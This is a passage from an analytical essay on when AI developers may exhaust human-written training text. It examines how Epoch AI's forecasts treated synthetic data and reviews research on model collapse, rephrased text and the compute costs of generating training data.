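with N in billions of parameters. This supports the idea of a floor, but the loss approaches it much faster than in the Chinchilla formula. A tenfold larger model removes about 90% of the remaining error from finite size, compared with 55% in the calculation by Villalobos and colleagues. If the same held at 300 trillion tokens, developers would get most of the benefit from the first tenfold increase in compute and reach the plateau sooner.

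Very large models would also be expensive to run. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the undertrained model has 1,500 trillion parameters, while an equally good compute-optimal model would have about 75 trillion if there were enough text to train it. The undertrained model therefore costs 20 times as much to run per token. In the profit model with h = 2, a price 20 times higher would cut demand by a factor of 400.

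Developers could avoid much of this cost through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of eight models with 300 million parameters each, then distilled them into a single model of the same size. The single model kept 83% of the improvement from averaging and cost an eighth as much to run. If distillation works as well for frontier models, developers could use large undertrained models mainly as teachers for smaller ones.

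The developer would still have to pay for training the giant model. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects natural text to run out in about 2029. It argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in compute past about the same year unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, it expects that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Undertraining would then last much longer than six years, but with much slower progress each year.

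## Why synthetic data stayed out of the 2022 and 2024 estimates

Repetition and undertraining get more out of a fixed amount of human text. Synthetic data could replace some of that text or add to it. Epoch AI's researchers discussed this possibility in 2022 and twice in 2024, but left synthetic data out of their main estimates each time.

### The reasons the forecasters gave

Villalobos and colleagues left synthetic data out of their 2022 estimates because they were unsure how useful it would be for training and what it would cost. In the summary of their June 2024 forecast, Epoch AI gave a more specific reason: synthetic data was "not yet well understood" and had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas, such as mathematics and coding. Cost is not among the reasons given in the summary.

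That August, Epoch AI published a broader report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, on whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year given limits on electric power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. Epoch AI expected synthetic data to help with a data shortage. But research was still at an early stage and the evidence was mixed, so Epoch AI "conservatively" excluded all synthetic data.

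Leaving out synthetic data was a cautious choice for the August report, which estimated how large a training run could be. Omitting a data source can only lower the estimated supply, so a finding that there is enough data would still hold if synthetic data were included. The report concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Compute-optimal training at that scale takes about 820 trillion tokens, which is within the range Epoch AI expected to be available without synthetic data.

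The June forecast also leaves out synthetic data, which makes its exhaustion date earlier. An earlier date is a cautious basis for preparing for a shortage, but it is biased as an estimate of the most likely date.

### Early evidence on model collapse

Much of the doubt about synthetic data concerned model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described the effect. It appeared between the two Epoch AI publications, though an earlier version had circulated since 2023.

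The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model read each block of 64 tokens in the training text and wrote the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model, and so on. Models trained without any of the original text still learned the task but did worse, with perplexity rising from 20 to 28. Mixing in a random 10% of the original text at each step kept the degradation minor.

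When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears once, on average, in a dataset of a given size, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The fact still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset, and once it is gone, no later model can recover it. After five generations, the chance that it has vanished is 73%.

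Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, asked what this loss does to scaling laws. In their simplest model, the error of a model trained on synthetic data is roughly

E ≈ T^(−c) + T₀^(−c)

T₀ is the number of human samples used to train the generator, T is the number of samples it produces for the next model, and c is a positive constant that depends on how much of the data is rare. When T is much larger than T₀, the first term almost disappears, but the second doesn't change. The next model therefore can't do much better than the generator, however many samples the generator produces. After ten generations of training each model on the previous one's output, the second term is ten times as large.

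They also studied mixing in some human data. The error stays flat for a while, then starts to fall again, but in the long run it depends only on the number of human samples in the mix. If real language models behaved like this, a developer with a fixed stock of human text would eventually gain nothing from adding synthetic text, and it would be correct to leave synthetic text out of a forecast.

But this simplest model learns by memorising and is trained on the generator's unfiltered output. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their predictions by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text and by training a small model to find greatest common divisors. They confirmed that returns can flatten, but also found conditions in which synthetic data helped.

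### Keeping the human data

Both papers focused mainly on models trained entirely on synthetic data, but in practice a developer would keep the human text and add synthetic data to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, two months before the June forecast.

Researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size for training the next model. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data.

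The performance of models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so a larger dataset was not the whole explanation.

They also proved a result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When synthetic data replaces the earlier data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times the first model's error. When synthetic data is added to the earlier data, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. The total is then about 1.5 times the first model's error after ten generations, and it never exceeds 1.65 times, however many follow.

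These results weaken the case for expecting collapse, but they give a forecaster little reason to increase the stock. After five generations of accumulation, a model trains on five times as many tokens and reaches a loss that is equal or somewhat lower. Five times as much fresh human text should have helped considerably more. The experiment shows that unfiltered synthetic text can be harmless when developers keep the original data, which is different from showing that it can replace human text. (The "real" data was also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories.)

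Some of the disagreement came from differing definitions of model collapse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers counted any increase in error as collapse, while others required the error to grow without limit. One group saw an image model's error double by the fifth generation and then level off, and called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse.

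Schaeffer and colleagues judged that developers could easily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios, although they took the loss of rare material seriously. Three of these four researchers had also worked on the accumulation experiments or closely related ones, so their judgment is not independent. Others have since drawn similar conclusions. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites many studies in which error stayed bounded when developers kept the human data and added to it. In 2024, however, most of this work was very new or had not yet appeared.

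### Success where a program can check the answer

The best evidence in favour of synthetic data came from mathematics. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Hardly any human geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can check, so the researchers generated their own.

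The synthetic data began as nearly a billion random geometric figures. A program that applies the rules of geometry worked out what must be true of each figure, then traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Removing duplicates left about 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of these proofs needed an extra construction, such as a point or line that the theorem doesn't mention. The language model learned to find such constructions, which is the hard part of many olympiad problems.

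AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier method had solved ten. When Trinh and colleagues trained it on only 20% of the synthetic data, it solved 21, so five times as much data let it solve four more problems.

Collapse wasn't a danger here because the proofs came from a rule-based program, which doesn't pass on a language model's mistakes. Relying on rules also limits how far the result applies to ordinary text, because no program can work out from first principles what a travel guide or a history of Portugal should contain. Even within geometry, a quarter of the olympiad problems that Trinh and colleagues considered couldn't be expressed in the system's specialised language.

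In its August report, Epoch AI suggested that the approach might spread beyond mathematics because checking work is often easier than producing it, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Tests can check code, and a language model might judge a story or a research paper well enough to be useful. This argument was plausible, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how much human text a given amount of synthetic text can replace. Neither the argument nor the experiments on collapse and geometry provided one. The experiments measured whether models got worse, or whether they solved more problems in one field.

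### OpenAI's 100 billion words a day

The quantity of synthetic text was easier to estimate. Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*, reported a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Altman put the output of all people on Earth at about 100 trillion words a day, a thousand times as much.

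Villalobos and colleagues used the OpenAI figure to illustrate how much text models can produce. A year of that output, about 46 trillion tokens, is three times the size of Llama 3's training dataset. But adding it once to an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens raises the stock by only 15%. At the usual growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, this delays exhaustion by

log₁₀(346/300) / 0.38 = 0.16 years

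or about two months. To gain a full year, developers would need 420 trillion extra tokens, which is nine years of output at that rate.

Synthetic data looks unimportant in this calculation only because of how much text OpenAI was producing in early 2024. *Output per frontier AI model*, a web page that collects such figures, quotes OpenAI's statement that it was generating 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. OpenAI's output grew almost threefold a year from then until February 2024, already faster than training datasets were growing. The page also quotes a remark from December 2025 that an AI company might be generating something like 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, which is 80 times the 2024 figure, a year's output would be 12 times the effective stock of human text.

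The table shows how much a year of output would delay exhaustion, if developers added it once to the 300 trillion tokens.

| Share of output as useful as good human text | 100 billion words a day | 10 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 months | 2.9 years |
| 10% | 6 days | 11 months |
| 1% | less than a day | 7 weeks |

The December 2025 figure is a rough spoken estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the main limit is now the value of each token rather than the number of tokens. Existing model output is mostly replies to users, many of whom ask similar questions, and a model's answers mostly draw on text it has already learned from. There is little reason to expect much of this output to be as valuable for training as new human writing.

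On the day of the June 2024 forecast, the Associated Press quoted Altman expressing similar doubts about synthetic data (O'Brien, 2024). He said OpenAI had experimented with generating lots of it, but that it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate "like, a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data" and feed them back in. Generating a quadrillion tokens would have taken OpenAI about 22 years at its early 2024 pace, and would take 100 days at 10 trillion a day.

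But developers can generate training data on demand instead of relying on old chat replies. They can choose the topics, spend more compute on each answer and discard the bad ones. Forecasters therefore need to know how much useful text developers can generate this way, and at what price.

### The cost of generating text on demand

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating a token of synthetic data would take about as much compute as training on it. The estimate assumes that an older model writes all the text for a new model with ten times its training compute. The older model works through each answer step by step, which takes ten times its usual compute per token. If it wrote normally, the new model would be learning from a weaker model's text. Epoch AI had previously found that this kind of step-by-step reasoning improves answers about as much as ten times more training compute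 would, so the older model's text should be about as good as that of a model with the new model's training compute.

Synthetic data therefore roughly doubles the compute needed for the whole project. If compute grows fourfold a year, as the August report assumes, it doubles every six months, so a developer that had to replace all its human text would reach each scale of training about six months late.

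Synthetic text wouldn't have to replace all human text at first. Training with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP takes about 410 trillion tokens. If human text supplies 300 trillion of these and synthetic text supplies the other 110 trillion, the project needs 28% more compute, which is about two months of growth in training compute. The synthetic share would then rise with every larger model.

The result depends on several choices, which the next table varies one at a time. Apart from the first row and the AlphaGo Zero ratio, the figures are new calculations, not Epoch AI's.

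| Assumption | Generation compute, compared with training | Total compute | Delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.05 times | 2.05 times | 6 months |
| Generator writes normally | 0.11 times | 1.11 times | 1 month |
| New model trains on each token for four epochs | 0.26 times | 1.26 times | 2 months |
| New model is overtrained tenfold | 3.3 times | 4.3 times | 1.1 years |
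| Developer keeps only one text in ten | 10.5 times | 11.5 times | 1.8 years |
| Same ratio as AlphaGo Zero | 100 times | 101 times | 3.3 years |

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Epoch AI cited it as a precedent for devoting a lot of compute to generating data, since DeepMind used about 100 times as much on simulated games as on training the model. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, so DeepMind could be sure that the games provided a reliable training signal.

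Of these assumptions, strict filtering matters most for ordinary text. A developer that discards nine texts out of ten pays ten times as much for each one it keeps. Training on the remaining texts several times, or using them for several models, would offset part of that expense.

The estimate is weaker on quality than on price because it assumes that step-by-step reasoning improves training text as much as it improves answers to test questions. That seems reasonable for physics problems but less so for local news, where the difficulty is knowing what happened. Epoch AI also warned that quality usually stops improving once compute per answer has risen 10- to 100-fold, and that imperfect checks could make it level off sooner.

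Still, cost alone was not a good reason to leave synthetic data out, because a delay of six months, or even two years, would have fitted easily into a forecast with an 80% interval of six years. The forecast lacked an estimate of how much the synthetic text would be worth as training data.

### A five-year limit on text, with images counted

The August report did extend the supply of data beyond text. Its estimate for text alone started from 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, about 30 times the largest known training dataset. Compute-optimal training on 30 times as many tokens requires 30 times as many parameters, so compute must grow 900-fold. At fourfold growth a year, this takes 4.9 years. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to reach a "data wall" for text in about five years, or around 2029.

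The same calculation with the June forecast's inputs, a stock of 300 trillion tokens and growth of 2.4-fold a year, gives 3.4 years. Slower dataset growth accounts for about 0.9 years of the difference, and the larger stock for 0.6. The stock is larger because Epoch AI now assumed that a fifth of web text was good enough and that repetition made this text worth five times as much, which cancelled out the reduction for quality. In June, the middle of its range for repetition had been closer to three times.

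Epoch AI then added images, video and audio. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and valued each image or second at 22 tokens of text. That adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. With all the uncertainties included, the supply for 2030 came to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. (A quadrillion is 1,000 trillion. Elsewhere the report gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which fits its compute figures better.)

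The top of the range, 24 quadrillion tokens, requires several generous assumptions to hold at once. The calculation starts with two quadrillion tokens of web text and adds four quadrillion from 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each. It then assumes that this total doubles by 2030, that filters remove 80% of it, and that developers train on the rest for ten epochs.

Even with a range this wide, Epoch AI expected power and chips to run short before data. Including synthetic data would have raised the upper end but not changed the report's main conclusion.

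### A missing formula and an unlimited stock

Epoch AI's stated reasons don't fully explain why the forecasts gave no estimate for synthetic data, not even a very uncertain one. Two further explanations seem likely. Epoch AI gave neither, and both are inferences from how the forecasts treated other inputs.

One reason the estimates left out synthetic data is that nobody had published a formula for converting synthetic tokens into human ones across ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues also left out the value of repeating data in 2022, but counted it in 2024, after Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted a formula for it. Villalobos and colleagues conceded that their arguments about alternative sources were "mostly qualitative", and wrote that a better understanding of data quality could make numerical estimates possible.

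The lack of a fitted formula for the value of synthetic data can't fully explain why the estimates left it out, because Epoch AI was evidently willing to use rough numbers elsewhere. It had no fitted formula for the value of images either, but it included them, using a central guess of 22 tokens per image from a range of 2 to 290. Its estimate that 10–40% of web text was good enough for training was also a judgement based on a few experiments.

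The other explanation is that synthetic data has no fixed stock to estimate. An image's value as training data is uncertain, but the number of images is finite, so a forecaster can multiply the two. Models can produce as much text as their owners will pay for, so a forecast that included synthetic text would have no date when the stock runs out.

Even if the supply of synthetic data is unlimited, using it takes extra compute, and Epoch AI's own estimate of that compute suggests a way to include it. Forecasters could have kept the date for human text and added a second projection in which developers continue with synthetic data at twice the compute. They could also have tried a range of values for how much synthetic text adds to the effective stock. If it added up to twice the effective stock, exhaustion would come up to 1.3 years later.

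The lack of a measured value therefore seems to be the better explanation. Synthetic data has no fixed stock, so forecasters could not simply add it to the web pages in the total, but a forecaster who knew the value of each token could have worked around that.

### How the press reported the dates

One objection to the forecasts is that leaving out synthetic data misled readers. A date when human text runs out is easily mistaken for a date when AI stops improving, and some coverage in 2024 encouraged this mistake.

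The headline on O'Brien's article said AI developers "could run out of human-written text as early as 2026". It was accurate about what would run out, but it used the earliest year in the 80% interval. Fortune ran a version of the story under a photograph of Altman, with a caption warning of a "bottleneck" that could hurt OpenAI in the near future. The Economist's *AI Firms Will Soon Exhaust Most of the Internet's Data* (2024) gave no date in its headline, but "soon" also suggested that the shortage was near.

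A feature in Nature that December went further. It first correctly described the forecast as comparing datasets with public online text, but then restated it as a prediction that AI was "likely to run out of training data in about four years' time". This wording left out the limit to public online text, so it reads as if developers had no other source of data, synthetic or otherwise. The article also put the internet's total stock of text at 3,100 trillion tokens, without explaining that the 2028 date depends on an effective stock a tenth as large. If developers could use all 3,100 trillion, they would run out about 2.7 years later.

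Some details changed as the story spread. O'Brien confused overtraining with repetition, writing that researchers sometimes "overtrain" on the same sources multiple times. In January, Fortune (2025) gave the forecast's range as 2028 to 2032, although the published interval begins in 2026. Fortune called that range slightly more conservative than Elon Musk's claim that human data had already run out in 2024.

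The articles discussed synthetic data below their headlines, usually as a doubtful substitute. O'Brien called it "less-reliable" and quoted Nicolas Papernot, a researcher on the model collapse paper, who compared training on AI output to photocopying a photocopy. The more balanced Nature feature called synthetic data a potentially massive source, explained that it worked well in areas with firm rules, and reported that OpenAI was already using it.

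The forecasters' best defence is that they never predicted an end to progress. In the June paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that reliance on public human text could not continue for another decade, but that developers would probably adopt other sources before it ended. They concluded that the industry was likely to overcome the bottleneck, and named synthetic data as one of the ways. Epoch AI reasoned in its summary that AI companies, which were spending far more on compute than on data, would shift money towards data if it became scarce. It concluded, "We expect such efforts to succeed." Villalobos told Nature, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies."

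This answers the charge that Villalobos and colleagues hid the alternative, but not the complaint about emphasis. The short description at the top of their web summary gives the size of the stock and the years 2026 to 2032 but doesn't mention synthetic data. They say in the last paragraph that they expect developers to find a way around the shortage. Besiroglu's comment to the Associated Press about a "serious bottleneck" also sounded more pessimistic than the paper's conclusion.

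The 2024 forecast gave a median and an 80% interval for the date when human text would run out, but no probability for the expectation that developers would overcome the shortage. In 2022, Epoch AI had published its team's estimate of a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. The 2024 summary gave journalists no comparable figure to report alongside the date.

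## How synthetic data entered the forecasts from 2025

In September 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind had commissioned. Its chapter on data concludes that data won't run out by 2030, although human-written text might. Epoch AI had left synthetic data out of its estimates a year earlier to be cautious, but now gave it as one of two reasons for expecting developers to have enough data.

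### What *AI in 2030* counted

The estimate of the amount of human text hardly changed. Epoch AI still thought the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrained.

Its other reason was multimodal data (images, video and audio), which might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, as the chapter estimates, a tenfold larger stock would last 2.3 years longer, enough to extend the supply from 2028 to 2030. So the claim that data will last until 2030 doesn't depend on synthetic data, if models learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Epoch AI was unsure about that, because models still did worse with images than with text.

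The chapter estimates only how much synthetic data could be produced. Output at OpenAI's early 2024 rate could add tens of trillions of tokens to the stock each year, but a year of that output would delay exhaustion by only about two months. Epoch AI didn't estimate how much human text a synthetic token can replace, or give an exhaustion date that includes synthetic data. It based its argument on how developers had begun to train reasoning models.

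### Why reasoning training needs little human text

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a programming exercise that comes with tests. The model writes many attempts, and the program runs the tests on each one. Training then makes the model more likely to take the steps that led to a pass. The improved model tries again, so every round produces new text to learn from. A second epoch on a web page only repeats the same text.

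The amount of human data depends on the number of problems, while the compute depends on the number and length of the attempts. Suppose a developer has 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, one round produces 16 billion tokens, and 100 rounds produce 1.6 trillion. These inputs are invented, but the totals are in line with the estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

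Developers made the same argument before Epoch AI did. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, noted that the supply of data limits ordinary pretraining. It described reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, as a way for models to expand their own training data by exploring.

Epoch AI repeated its 2024 argument that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Generating and checking answers this way takes extra compute for the many attempts, for the simulated environment in which the model acts, and sometimes for a language model that judges the results. Epoch AI also noted that an ability the model lacks entirely may never appear in its attempts, because a model can only produce text that is already somewhat likely for it. Epoch AI still expected synthetic data to matter, because developers can also use information from outside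 the model, such as test results.

Checked solutions affect a forecast by changing how developers divide their compute, and therefore how much text they need. If half of all training compute goes to reasoning, the compute-optimal dataset for the other half is smaller by a factor of √2. Human text then lasts about five months longer if datasets grow at the usual rate of 2.4-fold a year. If nine tenths of compute goes to reasoning, the text lasts 1.3 years longer.

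Epoch AI wrote only that a shift towards reasoning might slow the growth of human-written training data. The effect could be much larger if pretraining stopped growing. If developers held pretraining at Grok 4's budget, enough for about 41 trillion tokens, and put all further compute into reasoning, they would never use up the stock of human text.

### Dates published since

Epoch AI's web page for the June 2024 forecast still shows the original estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, which covers only human text. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, which gives a date of about 2029, also covers only human text.

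Others have said that the date has already passed. Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said in a podcast interview, "We've already run out of data", and expected AI to rely more on synthetic data. His remark was not a forecast built from a stock of data and a growth rate. ArnoldIT's blog post *AI and Data Exhaustion* (2025) took the quotation from The Independent.

To include synthetic data, a forecaster would need an exchange rate, the number of human tokens that a synthetic token replaces. What to do with that number depends on the kind of synthetic data:

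- **Rephrased text** restates existing documents. It gets more value out of each human token, as repetition does, so a forecast would multiply the effective stock.
- **Freshly written text**, such as a textbook chapter that a model writes from a few keywords, draws on the model's general knowledge. A forecast would add it to the stock, in an amount that depends on compute.
- **Checked solutions and agent transcripts**, which record a model using software tools, mostly belong to the training that follows pretraining. They reduce the demand for text.

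There may be no way to measure how much human text agent transcripts replace, because people rarely write down the kind of step-by-step work that the transcripts record. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, described a system built to fill this gap, which invents tools and tasks and records models working through them. The best measurements of how much human text synthetic data replaces are for rephrased text.

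### How much rephrasing adds

In the same report, Kimi Team compared rephrasing encyclopedia text with repeating it, using an early version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The team tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original, for ten epochs | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version, for ten epochs | 27.4% |
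| Ten rephrased versions, for one epoch each | 28.9% |

The first of the ten rephrasings brought 70% of the total gain. In the final training data, Kimi Team rephrased each large collection of knowledge at most twice. It also called continued scaling with synthetic data an open area of research, and listed factual errors and very large datasets among the difficulties. A gain in test accuracy doesn't translate into a number of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how many tokens of human text a rephrasing is worth.

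Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, expressed the gain from synthetic data as an equivalent increase in human text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with the number of epochs and the weight decay tuned. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. With all 32 versions, the loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text. The gain had nearly levelled off by that point.

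The 32 versions averaged 708 tokens each, for a total of 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. These had the same effect as 96 million human tokens, so it took about 39 synthetic tokens to replace one human token. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the gain to 1.64 times. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times, with about 14 synthetic tokens replacing one human token. At the usual growth rate, gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times would delay exhaustion by five to eight months. These gains are in addition to the gain from repetition, which the comparison model already had.

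### Why there is no single exchange rate

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports a much larger gain. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as clear, well-structured prose or as questions and answers. At larger data budgets, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster when this rephrased text made up a third of the training data than with web text alone. Some of those budgets are extrapolations, because Kang and colleagues extended their curves for a 1-billion-parameter model to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the largest dataset they used.

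Rephrased text on its own was no better than ordinary web text, so each of its tokens was worth about one ordinary token. The mixture result implies a much higher value. If D tokens of the mixture are worth 5D tokens of web text, the rephrased third must account for 4.33D, which makes each rephrased token worth 13 ordinary ones. If they are worth 10D, each rephrased token is worth 28.

The likely reason is that rephrased text and web text make up for each other's weaknesses. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web, and that no single source covered all the words in their tests. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A forecaster would therefore have to specify the mixture before choosing a value for each synthetic token.

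Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web pages as their baseline, whereas Villalobos and colleagues discard 60–90% of web text before counting the stock. Rewriting a messy page into clear prose brings some of the same benefit as choosing a better page, so multiplying the stock from Villalobos and colleagues by five or ten would count that shared benefit twice.

In a smaller test at Meta, text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. Epoch AI assumed in its August 2024 cost estimate that using more compute for each token would improve the text.

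### A fivefold gain at 22 billion parameters

The largest experiment that bears on the exchange rate is from October 2026. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. A small model called SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten them as maths explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the error that no amount of scaling can remove depends on R, the share of rewritten text:

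L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R)

They predicted from runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP that the best share at 10²² FLOP would be 32%. They then trained models with 22 billion parameters on about 74 billion tokens, using four shares. The 32% mixture did best, with an average error of 0.983 bits per byte of test text, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone.

Roberts and colleagues estimated that a model trained only on natural text would need 5.01 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. A different fit gave 12 times, with an interval from 6 to 45. The fivefold figure does not measure the value of the text alone, because the comparison assumes that the developer also enlarges the model. By their fitted curves, matching the mixture would take a model about six times larger and 32 times as much compute.

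Their model of rewriting also implies that exhaustion would be delayed much less than if human text lasted five times as long. In the formula, rewrites improve the trained model by lowering the floor E, but they don't change the best number of training tokens. A developer who adopts the mixture would still train on a dataset of the usual size, 68% of it human. If the rewritten documents are already in the dataset, this reduces the need for human text as much as a stock 1.47 times as large would, which delays exhaustion by about five months.

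The fivefold figure can't simply be applied to larger runs either. The largest run they trained used 10²² FLOP, but their fit implies that the figure rises with compute and becomes infinite at 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4's estimated budget. Beyond that point, no amount of natural text would match the mixture, because in the formula even a tiny difference between two floors eventually outweighs any gain from more text.

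Reading and rewriting a document takes 4 FLOP per token for each parameter of the small rewriter. That is about 5% of the compute needed to train the 22-billion-parameter model on that token, so compute is not the obstacle in this setting.

### The text behind the generator

The rewriter was trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as the model it helped to train. Its data included large collections of code and mathematics, subjects that FineWeb-Edu covers less well. Some of the gain probably came from knowledge in those collections that the rewrites passed on. The same doubt applies to the results of Kim and colleagues, whose generator was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens while their own model had access to 200 million. A developer whose model has already been trained on all the usable human text can't get this benefit, because there is no generator trained on far more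 human text.

Roberts and colleagues tested this with a second experiment, in which 5 billion tokens of web text were the entire supply. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on that text once, then rewrote it as training data for a new model of the same size. The first model learned how to rewrite from 7 million tokens of examples by a stronger model. These examples equaled only 0.14% of the supply, so they could add little outside knowledge.

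The new model still benefited from rewritten text. Training it on natural text alone for more than about three epochs made it worse. With enough compute for 24 epochs, the best mixture tested was 71% rewritten text, with about 58 billion synthetic tokens derived from the same 5 billion tokens. The model trained on this mixture had an error of about 1.16 bits per byte. Using the whole compute budget to repeat the natural text gave a final error of 1.51, and the best intermediate version from that run had an error of 1.24.

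Their fitted formula for this model implies that matching the mixture would take roughly 23 billion tokens of fresh human text, 4.7 times the supply. Well-chosen repetition alone is equivalent to about twice the supply, so rewriting contributed a further factor of a little over two. This is a new calculation from their constants, and they didn't train the model on that much fresh text to check it. It is still the most relevant figure for a forecast, because a developer at the frontier would also have no model trained on more text to learn from.

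### Does the gain disappear in larger models?

A few months before that experiment appeared, another group had predicted that rephrasing would stop working at sizes well below the frontier. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, with up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens in addition. They put the exchange rate directly into the scaling law:

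L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η is the exchange rate. At η = 1 a paraphrased token is as good as a fresh one, and at η = 0 it is worthless. In their experiments η fell as more paraphrases accumulated, so that the total gain ηD′ approached a ceiling of R* times the fresh data:

R* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

For paraphrases, they found ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the model size cuts the ceiling by about 60%. The next table uses their constants to show the most each method could achieve at 20 tokens per parameter, with the original text counted as 1.

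| Parameters | Paraphrasing | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 times | 9 times |
| 600 million | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.03 times | 2.5 times |

If this prediction holds, a forecast should assume that rephrasing adds almost nothing, since a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. Roberts and colleagues rejected the prediction because their 22-billion-parameter model clearly gained from rewrites.

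Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of test text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured the error on documents from the same collection as their fresh training text, where paraphrases can add the least. Roberts and colleagues averaged over 16 sources, including social media and program code. A third of their improvement came from one code source, on which the error fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On two samples of ordinary web pages from the C4 collection, the model with rewrites did very slightly worse than the one without. Leaving out the code source would reduce the estimate from five times as much text to about three, if the rest of the fit stayed the same.

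Other results raise the same concern. Kimi Team rephrased encyclopedia text and tested factual recall. Some of the rewrites from SmolLM2 were maths explanations, and training on rewrites alone improved the 22-billion-parameter model's performance on mathematics far more than on general web text. These gains show that synthetic text can improve a model in chosen subjects, but they don't show that it can replace the web.

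When Roberts and colleagues repeated their work using DCLM, a different filtered web collection, as the starting text, rewrites still helped, but by less. Kang and colleagues expected high shares of rephrased text to work less well in larger models. In their extrapolations to 400 billion parameters, training on rephrased text alone gave worse results than training on ordinary web text, and a one-third share of rephrased text was slightly better than two thirds.

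### Text written from scratch

Text that models write from scratch has done worse in direct comparisons than text they rephrase. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters on topics from the web. Training only on these chapters gave a much higher loss than training on web pages. A model with 1 billion parameters did better with a mixture of one third textbooks than with web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture of two thirds textbooks never beat web text. Larger models gained less from the one-third mixture. Kang and colleagues saw signs of model collapse with the textbooks but not with rephrased text.

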